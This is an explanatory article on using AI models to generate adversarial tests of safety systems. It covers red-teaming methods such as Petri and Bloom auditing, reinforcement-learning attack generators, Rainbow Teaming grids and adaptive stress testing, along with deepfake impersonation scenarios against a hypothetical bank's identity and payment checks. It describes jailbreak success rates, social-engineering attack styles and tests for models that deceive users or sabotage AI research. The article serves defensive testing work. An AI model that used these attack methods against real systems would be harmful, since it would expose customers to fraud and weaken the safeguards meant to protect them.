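# Using capable AI to generate adversarial tests of safety systems, including deepfake scenarios

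## What is tested, and what question the test must answer

Adversarial testing is the practice of attacking a system under agreed conditions to learn where it fails before a real attacker does. The system can be a safeguard, such as a content filter, a deepfake detector, a bank's fraud check, a network defence, or the staff who respond to their alarms. AI models now do much of the attacking or write attacks for others to carry out. Language models can write thousands of fraudulent messages, and image, video and voice models can produce deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered recordings that pass for records of a real person or event.

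A safety system consists of a monitor and a response. The monitor is the classifier, detector or person that decides whether something harmful is happening. The response is whatever the alarm sets off, such as blocking a message, freezing a payment or having an engineer disconnect a server. The monitor is much easier to test, since running a thousand videos through a detector takes less work than staging one fraudulent phone call. But testing the monitor alone doesn't show whether the system prevents harm, because someone or something still has to act on the alarm.

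### The parts of a test

The target is the safety system under test, and the generator is the AI model that produces the test material. A scenario is a complete test case, made up of a situation, an attempt at harm, and the response the target should make. A judge decides whether the target failed, and can be a person, a fixed rule (such as whether money left the account), or another model. Testers also need harmless cases, because a monitor that flags everything would catch every attack but be useless. The monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags.

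A capable model can play two roles in such a test. It can write a fixed set of scenarios before testing begins, so every version of the target faces the same set and another team can repeat the test later. Or it can act as an adversary, changing each attempt based on how the target responded to the last. This is closer to the behavior of a determined criminal, who keeps trying after a refusal. But the attacks then depend on each target's weaknesses, so two targets attacked this way have not faced the same test.

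Both jobs have older forms. Red teaming, in which a friendly group plays the enemy, began in US military simulations of the Cold War in the 1960s, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). Aviation engineers developed automated attacks separately. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues attacked prototypes of ACAS X, the software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Their program used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to steer simulated flights towards a near-collision, favouring the most probable route. They wanted probable failures because almost any system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment.

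Language models began to take over the attacker's role in 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to write 500,000 questions for a chatbot and a classifier to judge the replies. The chatbot answered offensively 3.7 percent of the time, which gave 18,444 failures. Perez and colleagues also trained question generators on the chatbot's reactions. One of these drew an offensive reply more than 40 percent of the time, but it mostly exploited a single weakness: 78 percent of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Human testers remained useful. Of the questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset, 36 percent were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 percent of the machine-written ones, and Perez and colleagues concluded that people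 and models probe different weaknesses. Later the same year, Anthropic released 38,961 attacks from its own red-team study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*.

The most obvious gain from using models was volume. Models also made tests more varied and gave testers some control over that variety. Perez and colleagues typically needed a one-sentence prompt and a few minutes of adjustment to point the generator at a new topic. Models can also carry an attack over several steps. In whole generated conversations, one offensive reply made further ones more likely, a pattern that single questions cannot reveal. Realistic media are the newest addition. *Cyber Risks Associated with Generative Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2025), a notice from Singapore's Ministry of Law to regulated dealers, summarises two papers by the country's financial regulator. It lists impersonation, fake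 payment instructions and altered video in remote identity checks among the techniques that criminals use. Testers have to produce such material to find out whether a check withstands it.

### Four questions, four designs

A tester may want to know whether the target can fail at all, how often it fails, which of two versions is better, or whether the response works in time. The work on ACAS X touches on all four questions, and the figures it produced are very different from one another.

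A single confirmed case is enough to show that a failure exists, however it was found. Lee and colleagues defined failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They searched 100 simulated encounters for such near-collisions and found them in 18. That 18 percent is not an estimate of the risk in real flight, because they drew starting positions that were likely to lead to a near-collision, and the program then chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause one. For the other 82 encounters, they could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it, so a search of this sort cannot prove that a system has no weaknesses.

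A failure rate depends on the mix of cases, so to measure it the tester has to draw scenarios in the proportions in which they occur, without steering them towards failure. In simulations of nearly six million encounters, ACAS X had about 1.7 near-collisions per 10,000. The same version had about 187 per 10,000 on a different set of 100,000 encounters, because the mix of encounters was different. Testers can model ordinary air traffic from radar records, but nobody has an equivalent record of future fraud attempts. A failure rate for a fraud check therefore always rests on an assumed mix of attacks, and the tester should state that assumption beside the rate.

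To compare two versions of a system, testers need to run both on the same scenarios, with the same number of tries, and have the same judge assess the results. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel simulators and searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which only ACAS X failed. They found 28 near-collisions among 27,000 flight paths, while the reverse search found 39 in which only TCAS failed. The count favours ACAS X, but the 28 cases are more useful to its developers because they show the conditions in which it performs worse than TCAS. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS to spare pilots unnecessary alarms, and this delay can be a disadvantage at high climb and descent rates.

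Comparisons between attacks easily go wrong when one attack gets more attempts than the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) critiques a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. One method scored 89 percent and the other 31 percent, but the first was scored on the best of 392 responses per request and the second on a single response. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1 percent and *K* at 392, that is 98 percent, so the published scores could not show which method was better.

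A judge that makes different kinds of error on different systems also distorts the comparison between them. In a worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each truly fail half the time and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both, but because its errors differ in kind, the measured failure rates average 46 and 60 percent.

Whether a response works in time depends on how quickly people act and how much time they have. ACAS X typically issues its first instruction 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. The simulated pilots took five seconds to begin obeying, and in several encounters the two aircraft crossed in altitude during that delay, so a pilot told to climb began climbing from underneath the other aircraft. A test that ended when the system issued its instruction would have missed this failure. The simulated pilots always obeyed, and always after the same delay,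 so testers who want to know how real staff respond need to include them in the test.

### Threat model, definition of failure, pass mark

The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the software-security organisation OWASP, sets out eight phases, starting with planning and reaching exploitation only in the fourth. Planning matters because every figure from such a test depends on choices somebody made before the first attack.

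A threat model describes who attacks, with what knowledge, access, skill and budget. Chouldechova and colleagues formalise it for jailbreaks as a triple (*s*, *D*, *C*), which also works well for other targets. The criterion *s* defines what counts as a successful attack. The distribution *D* describes which goals attackers pursue and in what proportions. The conditions *C* cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, including whether the attacker can practise on the target itself. Leaving *D* vague is a common cause of meaningless attack success rates. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, for which the rate can mislead unless the attacks fall within banking and finance.

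The definition of failure should be concrete enough that two people who read the same record reach the same verdict. It also has to exist separately from the judge, because judges often apply definitions poorly and their errors can't be measured without one. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that it included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests filed under political activities, they judged that complying would clearly break the provider's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be harmless in two. The study that used the set had reported a success rate above 80 percent in that category and read it as a serious weakness, but most of the answers it counted as successes were ones the policy did not clearly forbid.

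The test also needs a pass mark, the result that the target must reach to go into service or stay there. The pass mark needs at least two numbers, one for attacks and one for harmless cases, because a designer can nearly always improve one by making the other worse. For example, the developers of ACAS X could have made it intervene earlier against sudden manoeuvres, but it would then have given more alerts to pilots who were in no danger. Testers who choose the trade-off after seeing the results will be tempted to choose one that the target already meets.

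The pass mark also needs a stated unit. Attack success rate, the usual headline figure, has two meanings in the literature. Srivastava and colleagues define it as the share of all attempts that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates tend to give the share of goals the attacker reached, often after many attempts at each. The two figures can differ greatly for the same target.

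### How the wording of instructions steers a test

Somebody also has to tell the testers, human or machine, what to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, expertise required, time allowed, and whether they defined harm. The instructions for one well-known exercise were little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others included a taxonomy with criteria for each category.

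To measure the effect, they took five real instruction texts and had a model rewrite each for three areas of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. A single attacking model produced 100 attacks from each version, and these went to five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks in total, 20,812 gave usable results. Everything else stayed the same, including the judge.

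Attack success varied with the wording of the instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included worked examples, compared with 14.4 percent when they didn't. Instructions with explicit definitions of harm had a lower success rate than those without, at 15.1 percent compared with 18.7. Short and long instructions both did better than medium-length ones. The effect of adding detail about the risk depended on the type of harm. The most specific wording worked best for psychological harm, at 22.7 percent, while the vaguest worked best for physical harm. On one well-guarded target, requests for physical harm in general succeeded 13.9 percent of the time, compared with 5.3 percent for requests that named a particular poison. Changing the area of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for changing the target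 model.

These effects are real but modest. Together, the instruction properties explained about 6 percent of the variation in outcomes. Some effects are also less certain than others. Feffer and colleagues assigned the area of harm and the level of detail themselves, but only recorded length, examples and definitions afterwards. Whether a version had examples or definitions depended entirely on which of the five source texts it came from, so another feature of those texts may be responsible for their apparent effects. A model read the instructions, although the source texts were written for people, and human testers may react differently. The main patterns held when a stronger, proprietary model served as the attacker.

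If an exercise finds few failures of some kind, the instructions may be the reason, and a test cannot show that a system is free of harms that nobody asked the testers to look for. Feffer and colleagues want testers to publish their instructions, or at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions. The result on definitions is also in tension with the advice to define failure in advance. A sensible solution is to give the judge the full definition and brief the attacker with several differently worded versions, so that strict scoring does not narrow the search.

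### A specification: the bank and the impersonator

A hypothetical bank that opens accounts by selfie video and approves large payments by phone or video call faces deepfake impersonation. Singapore's Ministry of Law includes both channels in its list of vulnerable points, which covers non-face-to-face dealings, transaction authorisation and ongoing customer verification.

For account opening, the bank can take its pass marks from *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which sets out the requirements of NIST, the US standards institute, for services that verify identity. A face-matching algorithm may wrongly accept a stranger at most once in 10,000 comparisons and wrongly reject the right person at most once in 100. For remote checks, the service also needs a liveness detector, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera, and impostors must get past it in fewer than 7 percent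 of attempts. Performance for any demographic group may be at most 25 percent worse than for the whole population. For example, if the system wrongly rejects 0.6 percent of all applicants, no group's figure may exceed 0.75 percent. The alarm threshold must be the same for everyone. Independent laboratories must test the algorithms periodically, and the service must assess them under conditions close to real use, including the devices that customers own.

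Those marks apply to components, and the bank also needs one for the whole system. If attempts are independent, an impostor who gets past the liveness detector 7 percent of the time has a 1 − 0.93^10 probability, or about 52 percent, of getting past it at least once in ten attempts. With three attempts, the probability is about 20 percent. So the bank limits attempts to three and sets a stricter mark per victim, which the detector, the face matcher and the human reviewer must meet together. In the table below, the figures labelled NIST come from NIST, and the rest are the bank's own choices. A real bank would set them by weighing its fraud losses against the inconvenience to customers.

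| | Opening an account by selfie video | Approving a payment above $50,000 by call |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Face matcher, liveness detector, trained reviewer for doubtful cases | Employee on the call, with software that scores voice and video for signs of synthesis |
| Response | Refusal, or a hold until the applicant visits a branch | Refusal, or a hold and a call back to the number on file |
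| Attacker | Fraud group after money, with no insider | The same |
| Knowledge | Victim's public photos and videos, a copy of the victim's identity document, the bank's published procedure | Public recordings of the victim's face and voice, the victim's account details, the bank's published procedure |
| Access and skill | The ordinary app; generators that anyone can buy or download; sees only acceptance or refusal | Ordinary phone and video lines; the same generators; no control of the victim's phone |
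| Budget | Three attempts per victim | Two calls per victim |
| Failure | An account in the victim's name becomes usable | Money leaves the victim's account |
| Pass mark for attacks | Failure for at most 5 in 100 victims; for the liveness detector alone, NIST's limit of under 7 in 100 attempts | Failure for at most 2 in 100 victims |
| Pass mark for harmless cases | At most 3 in 100 genuine applicants refused or held; for the face matcher alone, NIST's limit of 1 in 100 | At most 3 in 100 genuine requests refused or held |
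| Time limit for the response | 24 hours, when the account becomes usable | 30 minutes after approval, when the money leaves |

The attacker is assumed not to know how the detectors work, because an outside fraud group would not. A bank that feared a leak from its supplier would write a second threat model in which the attacker does know. The deepfake may reach the bank on a screen held up to the camera or as a video stream that replaces the camera's feed. NIST's 7 percent limit concerns what an impostor presents to the camera, but the bank applies it to each route separately so that a good result on one cannot hide a bad result on the other. Victims are chosen to match the bank's mix of customers by age, sex, skin tone and device. The harmless cases include people with cheap phones, bad lighting, head colds and poor connections, because an oversensitive detector would reject them.

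Failure in the payment channel means that money left. If the software misses a cloned voice but the employee's call back exposes it, the bank records a miss for the monitor and a success for the safety system as a whole. The bank gives no marks for spotting the signs of manipulation described in official advice, such as the annex to a March 2025 advisory by the Singapore Police Force, Monetary Authority of Singapore and Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2025), because a newer generator may no longer leave them. Human reviewers have a related gap in their preparation. NIST requires yearly assessment of people who compare faces and mentions relatives, twins and lookalikes as training material, to which this bank adds synthetic faces.

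The same specification supports all four designs. To learn whether any impostor can get through, the bank lets an adversary try anything within the limits of the table and treats one confirmed account as a finding. To measure the failure rate, it runs a fixed set of impersonations across its customer mix and counts the victims. When a supplier offers a new detector, the bank runs the old and new versions on identical recordings, and the new one has to let fewer impostors through without turning away more genuine customers. The 30-minute limit is the only part that recordings can't test, so someone has to ring the bank to test it.

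## Generating the scenarios

The bank's specification defines who the impostor is and what counts as a failure, but it doesn't include any scenarios. Someone still has to write the callers' scripts, the invented emergencies and the genuine requests that look suspicious. Published test sets are one source and work well for comparing versions, but they become outdated. Their contents end up in the training data of newer models, and models improve until the tests no longer measure anything of interest. Anthropic gives both problems as reasons for generating tests automatically.

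A model can generate scenarios in four main ways. It can expand a written list of harms, learn by trial and reward which attacks work, fill a grid of attack types one cell at a time, or steer a simulation towards an accident. The methods differ in how many attempts on the target they need and how they fail.

### Expanding a list of harms

In structured prompting, one model turns each entry in a written list into a situation and plays it out against the target, and another model scores the record. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, works this way. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to examine whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool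 to Meridian Labs* (2026). Version 3 came out at the same time.

Petri tests a language model, called the target, for harmful things it might do itself, such as deceiving a user. Each test begins with a seed instruction of a few sentences, which the tester supplies or takes from a library. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 instructions to that library. The running example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* is an instruction for a model called the auditor to play a user near the start of a manic episode and find out whether the target will support the user's destructive plans.

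The auditor plans the scene and writes the target's system message, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives. If the scene needs tools, such as a calendar or a database, the auditor declares them and later makes up what they return, so no real code runs. It then sends an opening message, for example from a user who hasn't slept for two days and wants to empty a savings account tonight and drive to Nevada. The auditor reads each reply from the target and writes the next message, until it stops or reaches a turn limit. A judge model then reads the whole transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of several dimensions, citing the messages that support each score. It also scores the quality of the audit.

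The auditor can also return the conversation to an earlier point, which Meridian Labs calls rollback. The target no longer has access to anything after that point, but the auditor does. If the target urged the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can go back, not mention the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. This shows whether the target's caution depended on one alarming detail.

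Rollback makes the auditor an adversary. An audit with ten branches gives the auditor ten attempts, and it can learn from each failed one, so one success means less than it would on a single try. Audits with rollback can therefore show that a failure exists, but they are poor at showing how often it occurs.

Bloom, which version 3 of Petri incorporates, is the better tool for measuring frequency. Petri covers many kinds of behaviour, whereas Bloom builds a set of tests for one. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes the steps:

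1. The tester describes the behaviour in concrete terms, ideally with two to five example conversations.
2. A model expands the description into an account of how the behaviour shows itself and which parts of each example demonstrate it.
3. From that account, the model writes the scenarios. Each has a setting, a system message for the target and an outline of what a successful test would look like. If the target is to act as well as talk, each scenario also has one to five simulated tools.
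4. The model writes variations, each changing one thing about a scenario, such as adding time pressure or making the user a manager.
5. It also writes a scoring guide that says what each range of scores means for this behaviour.
6. An auditor plays out every scenario against the target, and a judge scores the transcripts.

Five scenarios with two variations each make fifteen tests, counting the originals. Each variation changes only one thing, so the tester can see the effect of that change. If the target behaves well in the original but badly under time pressure, the pressure is a likely cause. A single pair of conversations could also differ by chance, so Bloom can repeat each test. By default it averages the repeats, but the tester can have it report the highest score instead. For a target that scores 2, 2, 3, 2 and 8 in five repeats, the average is 3.4 and the highest is 8. The average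 describes typical behaviour, while the highest score better indicates what a persistent user could get. Bloom also leaves rollback off by default.

A bank could adapt this method to test its payment calls. If a language model takes the first part of each call, the tester would describe the failure as releasing a payment without calling back the number on file. The auditor would play the caller and invent the account records. If an employee takes the calls, the same steps can still produce the scripts, but a person or a voice model has to perform them.

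The main advantages of structured prompting are speed and control. It needs no training and few exchanges with the target. Fifteen tests at Bloom's default limit of fifteen turns take at most 225 exchanges. Every intermediate product is a readable text file, so a fraud specialist can delete an implausible scenario or correct the scoring guide before any test runs. The finished set can be reused unchanged on later versions of the target. A new run of the generator would produce a different set, so Meridian Labs asks users to cite Bloom results with the full configuration.

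There is some evidence that the scores track real behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) applied the original version to four behaviours on 16 models. It reports that the scores correlated strongly with the researchers' own hand labels and reliably separated ordinary models from models deliberately made to misbehave. This supports the scoring more than the coverage, since a model trained to misbehave may do so more openly than one with an accidental weakness.

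The usual weakness is coverage, because the generator elaborates on what the description mentions. A fraud that nobody thought of is therefore unlikely to appear, and a vague description tends to produce similar scenarios. Scenarios can also look artificial enough for the target to recognise a test. Meridian Labs explains that an add-on called Dish reduces this problem by running the target with the system prompt and tools it has in real use.

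Refusals leave another kind of gap, because the models that run the test also have safety training and sometimes decline to handle the material. According to the change log from Meridian Labs, a refusal by the judge used to crash the test, but since version 3.0.6 Petri has kept the transcript and left the score blank. Testers should count those blanks. A judge is probably most likely to refuse the worst transcripts, so an average over the rest would make the target look safer than it is.

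### Training a generator by reinforcement learning

A generator can also learn from the target's reactions. It writes an attack, the target responds, a judge scores the response, and training makes high-scoring attacks more likely. The training objective usually has three terms:

*J* = E[*S*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀) + *λ* · E[*N*(*x*)]

Here *x* is an attack, *y* is the target's response and *S* is the judge's score, so the first term is the average score of the generator's attacks. The second term penalizes the generator for drifting from natural text. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, which measures how far the generator in training, *π*, differs from the same model before training, *π*₀, in the probabilities they give to possible texts. Without this penalty, the generator may write gibberish that happens to get a high score. The third term is a novelty bonus, which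 is larger when the attack differs from earlier ones. The weights *β* and *λ* set how much the penalty and the bonus count.

To see why the bonus matters, suppose three families of attack, A, B and C, succeed 90, 60 and 50 percent of the time, and the untrained generator uses each equally often. Replacing an attack from B or C with one from A always raises the average score, so with no penalty and no bonus, the best strategy is to use only A.

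The penalty slows this down but doesn't reverse it. With the penalty alone, the best achievable generator gives each attack a probability proportional to *π*₀(*x*) · exp(*S*(*x*)/*β*), where *S*(*x*) is the attack's average score. The table gives the resulting shares, rounded, for a light and a heavy penalty. The last row has no penalty, and the bonus equals *λ* times the share of recent attacks from other families.

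| | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Light penalty (*β* = 0.1), no bonus | 94% | 5% | 2% | 88% |
| Heavy penalty (*β* = 0.5), no bonus | 50% | 27% | 22% | 73% |
| No penalty, bonus with *λ* = 1 | 57% | 27% | 17% | 75% |

In the last row, the generator shifts towards whichever family currently gives the highest reward. Heavy use of A reduces A's bonus, and the shares settle where all three families give the same reward. This happens only if the bonus is large enough. When the generator uses only A, the reward is 0.9 for an attack from A and 0.6 + *λ* for one from B, so the generator keeps repeating A if *λ* is below 0.3.

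The heavy penalty only preserves variety that the generator already had, so it can fail to bring out a rare family, which is often the one worth finding for a tester. It seems to do almost as well as the bonus here, but if the untrained generator had used C once in a hundred attempts, the heavy penalty would have left C below 1 percent, while the bonus would still have raised it to 17 percent.

Perez and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022. Their generator that kept using the word "invisible" was the one they had trained with the lightest drift penalty, and its objective had no novelty bonus. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues added a novelty bonus in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024). They rewarded attacks that shared few word sequences with earlier attacks and also differed from them in meaning, measured by the distance between numerical representations of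 the sentences. Both measures are necessary because a paraphrase changes the words but keeps the idea. Their generator drew toxic replies even from a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had gone through extensive safety training.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits the problem into choosing goals for attacks and generating attacks that achieve them. A language model first lists varied goals and writes a scoring rule for each, so the variety of goals doesn't depend on the generator. The generator then produces a series of attacks for a goal. It sees its earlier attempts and gets a higher reward for an attack that differs from them in style. Separating goal from style also prevents the generator from getting the novelty reward by switching to an easier goal.

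Later work replaces the bonus with fixed requirements. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the task as choosing a set of attacks *A* that maximises the total severity of the failures it causes across six categories, including data theft and misuse of tools. The set may contain at most *N* attacks and must have a diversity of at least *δ* and a coverage of at least *γ*. Coverage is the share of categories in which at least one attack scores above a threshold, so a set that succeeds in four of the six has a coverage of 0.67.

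If a set of attacks were scored by adding up their severities, fifty near-copies of one strong attack would score very well. The diversity requirement rules out such a set. It is a constraint rather than a bonus because a generator could give up a bonus whenever repeating one attack scored higher. The coverage requirement can be impossible to meet if the target has no weakness in some category, so it works better as an instruction about where to keep looking than as a condition for finishing.

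Wei and colleagues start with curated examples, have a model mutate them, and keep the mutations that cause worse failures or add variety, rather than training the generator by reinforcement learning. They found 47 confirmed weaknesses in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. With the same number of queries, human experts found 12, fixed templates 18 and an earlier automated method 23. When they removed the diversity requirement, the attacks collapsed into a few templates, and without the coverage requirement whole categories went unexamined. These figures come from one fairly small model and a detector with 89 percent accuracy, so the ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere.

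Most older generators, though not that of Beutel and colleagues, needed an existing classifier to score the responses, usually one for offensive or dangerous content. A bank that wants to test for a new kind of fraud has no such classifier. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a generator that needs only a written description of the goal. A large language model turns the description into specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a scoring guide. The examples and disguises become prompts for a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which writes the attacks. The reward is low for output that contains no readable attack, slightly higher for an attack that fails, and high for one that succeeds.

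The generator was trained on 36,220 prompts, with some goals kept entirely out of training. Success on those goals was measured with detectors from garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models, rather than with the scoring guides that had supplied the rewards, because a generator can learn to satisfy a faulty guide without causing any real failure. The trained model still did better than its untrained version on the held-out goals. Both received the same detailed prompts, so the improvement came from the training and not from better instructions.

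A trained generator can find weaknesses specific to one target, including ones that nobody would have thought to list, but training it may take tens of thousands of attempts, each of them scored. The bank's impostor has two calls per victim and sees only acceptance or refusal. The bank could train the generator against a copy of its system, but the result would then describe an attacker with far more practice than the specification allows.

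Training also needs some early successes. Padmakumar and colleagues used a method that rewards each attack relative to others written from the same prompt. If they all fail in the same way, they get the same reward and the generator learns nothing. The method therefore works least well against well-defended targets, and a training run that produces no successful attack is weak evidence that the target is safe.

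### Filling a grid

Quality-diversity search keeps attacks varied by storing them in a grid. The tester defines the grid, for example with types of harm as rows and styles of attack as columns, and the search keeps the strongest attack it has found for each cell. An attack competes only with others in its own cell, so one very successful approach can't displace the rest.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan et al., 2024) applied the idea to language models. The program picks an existing attack from the grid and chooses a cell to aim at, favouring cells with weak entries. A model rewrites the attack to fit that cell, and the program discards the result if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise, the program tries the new attack on the target. A judge compares the response with the one that the cell's current attack produced, and the program keeps the better attack in the cell.

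Suppose a language model handles payment requests at the bank, and the tester is looking for three harms: changing a payee's details, releasing a held payment and disclosing customer data. The three styles are urgency, borrowed authority and gradual escalation, in which the caller begins with harmless requests. For simplicity, the judge scores each attempt from 0 to 10, and a score of 7 or more means the target failed. The tester starts with two attacks, an urgent request to change a payee (score 4) and a request for customer data with borrowed authority (score 6). Six steps of the search might then go as follows.

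| Step | Attack to rewrite | Cell aimed at | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data, authority (6) | Held payment, authority | 5 | Kept, because the cell was empty |
| 2 | Payee, urgency (4) | Payee, authority | 3 | Kept, because the cell was empty |
| 3 | Held payment, authority (5) | Payee, authority | 7 | Replaces the 3 |
| 4 | Payee, authority (7) | Payee, urgency | 2 | Discarded, because the 4 is better |
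| 5 | Payee, authority (7) | Payee, gradual escalation | 8 | Kept, because the cell was empty |
| 6 | Payee, gradual escalation (8) | Data, gradual escalation | 9 | Kept, because the cell was empty |

The grid then looks like this:

| | Urgency | Borrowed authority | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a payee | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Release a held payment | untried | 5 | untried |
| Disclose customer data | untried | 6 | 9 |

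Weak attacks in unusual places are worth keeping because they can lead to stronger ones. A search that kept only its best attack would have dropped the held-payment attack in step 1, because it scored 5 and the attack it came from scored 6. But the held-payment attack led to the first failure in step 3, which led to the attacks that scored 8 and 9.

The grid also helps the bank see how the target responds to different attacks. Gradual escalation worked for both harms the search tried it on, so the bank should test it next, starting with held payments. The low score for urgent payee requests means that the better of two attempts was weak. The untried cells provide no evidence about whether the target is safe against those attacks.

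The success rates in a finished grid cover only attacks that survived the competition, so they aren't the system's failure rates. Samvelyan and colleagues reported rates above 90 percent for such attacks against every model they tested, including versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. If the bank runs the stored attacks on a new version of its system to compare it with the old one, the new version has an advantage because the attacks were selected for working on the old one. A fair comparison needs a separate search against each version, with equal effort.

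The main drawback is the number of attempts, which grows quickly with the size of the grid. Ten harms and ten styles make 100 cells, and twenty attempts per cell make 2,000. A third axis with ten languages would raise that to 20,000. The typical failure is a badly chosen grid. The search rewards variety only along the axes the tester chose, so a grid of harms and styles won't reveal that the target fails mainly late in long conversations. An attack can also end up in the wrong cell if the rewriting changes its purpose, and one lucky verdict from the judge can keep a poor attack in place for a long time.

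### Searching a simulator for likely failures

None of these methods accounts for how probable a scenario is. This may not matter much for a fraud test, since a criminal will choose whatever works. But accidents happen by chance, so a system that has to withstand them needs to be tested for its most likely failures. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues used on the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, looks for these failures by making probability part of the reward.

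The search controls the disturbances in a simulation, meaning everything that happens by chance. In the ACAS X study these were the pilots' manoeuvres. At each step *t* the search picks a disturbance *a* with probability *p*(*a*), and the total reward for a run is:

*R* = Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ), if the run ends in a failure

*R* = Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ) − *d*, if it doesn't

Here *d* is the miss distance, the closest that the two aircraft came to each other. Without it, every run short of a near-collision would look equally unsuccessful, and the search would have no indication of whether it was getting closer to one. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the disturbances are independent, the sum is the log-probability of the whole run. Among all runs that end in failure, the one with the highest reward is therefore the most probable.

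In a hypothetical five-step simulation of a self-driving car, an ordinary event has a probability of 0.9 at each step. In one run, an oncoming car swerves into the test car's lane, with a probability of 0.00001, and the other four steps are ordinary. The reward is 4 · ln 0.9 + ln 0.00001, or about −11.9. In a second run, the test car hits a cyclist after three mildly unlucky events, each with a probability of 0.1: a parked van blocks the view, the cyclist brakes, and the road is wet. The other two steps are ordinary, so the reward is about −7.1. The search correctly ranks the second run higher, because it is about 120 times as likely.

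The units of *d* affect whether the search favours the collision. In a run with five ordinary steps where the vehicles pass 5 metres apart, the probabilities contribute only −0.5. With a penalty of one point per metre, the run scores about −5.5, which is better than the collision's −7.1, so the search would return an uneventful drive. With a penalty of ten points per metre, the same run scores about −50, and the search would return the collision.

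Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries branches of possible events and spends more attempts on those that have given good results. Their program chose the random seeds, the numbers that determine every chance event in a run, and observed the probability, the miss distance and whether a near-collision occurred. It didn't need access to the inside of the simulator, so the method is practical for complicated commercial software that the tester can run but not modify.

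Driving is harder to simulate than air traffic because a modern car relies on cameras. Pictures from a hand-built simulator look unlike a real street, and that difference may itself cause the car to fail. World models, which generate realistic video of how a scene continues, can avoid this problem. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines an attack search with such a video generator. The search proposes dangerous manoeuvres for another car, such as cutting in or tailgating, and refines them over several rounds so that they stay physically possible. The video generator then produces what the test car's cameras would see. The scenes raised the collision rates of several driving models, and manoeuvres found against one model often worked against others.

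*Challenger* scores manoeuvres for realism as well as danger, but unlike adaptive stress testing, it doesn't estimate their probability. The realism score can exclude a manoeuvre that no driver would attempt, but engineers can't use it to determine whether a plausible one happens every day or once in ten years. The generated world can also contain errors. If the video model sometimes makes a cyclist vanish behind a van, a search for collisions will tend to find and exploit that defect, so engineers have to check that each failure could happen on a real road.

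Adaptive stress testing depends on a good simulator and on realistic probabilities. If the probabilities are wrong, the search will return the wrong failures. Nobody has realistic probabilities for fraud attempts. A language model can calculate the probability of any sentence, but that is the probability that the model would write it, which is very different from the probability that a criminal would say it to a bank. The bank could still use the method for events on its own side of the call. Its records show how often the fraud desk is busy, a supervisor is absent or a customer doesn't answer the phone, and a search over those events could find the most likely way for a suspicious payment to go through before the 30 minutes are up.

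### An agent that chooses the attacks

All four methods take expertise to set up. Dreadnode, a US security company, has built an agent that automates much of the work. An operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent selects an attack method, writes the program, runs it, and sorts the results by severity. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) reports that the agent can draw on more than 45 attack methods, including Rainbow Teaming, and over 450 ways to transform a request, such as translation or role play.

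Their case study tested Llama Scout, a mid-size open model that Meta released in April 2025, on 68 goals concerning harmful content and bias. The agent used three kinds of attack, one that escalates gradually over a conversation and two that search through many rewordings. It combined these with four ways of disguising the requests, and also tried the requests undisguised. It ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. The reported success rate was 85 percent.

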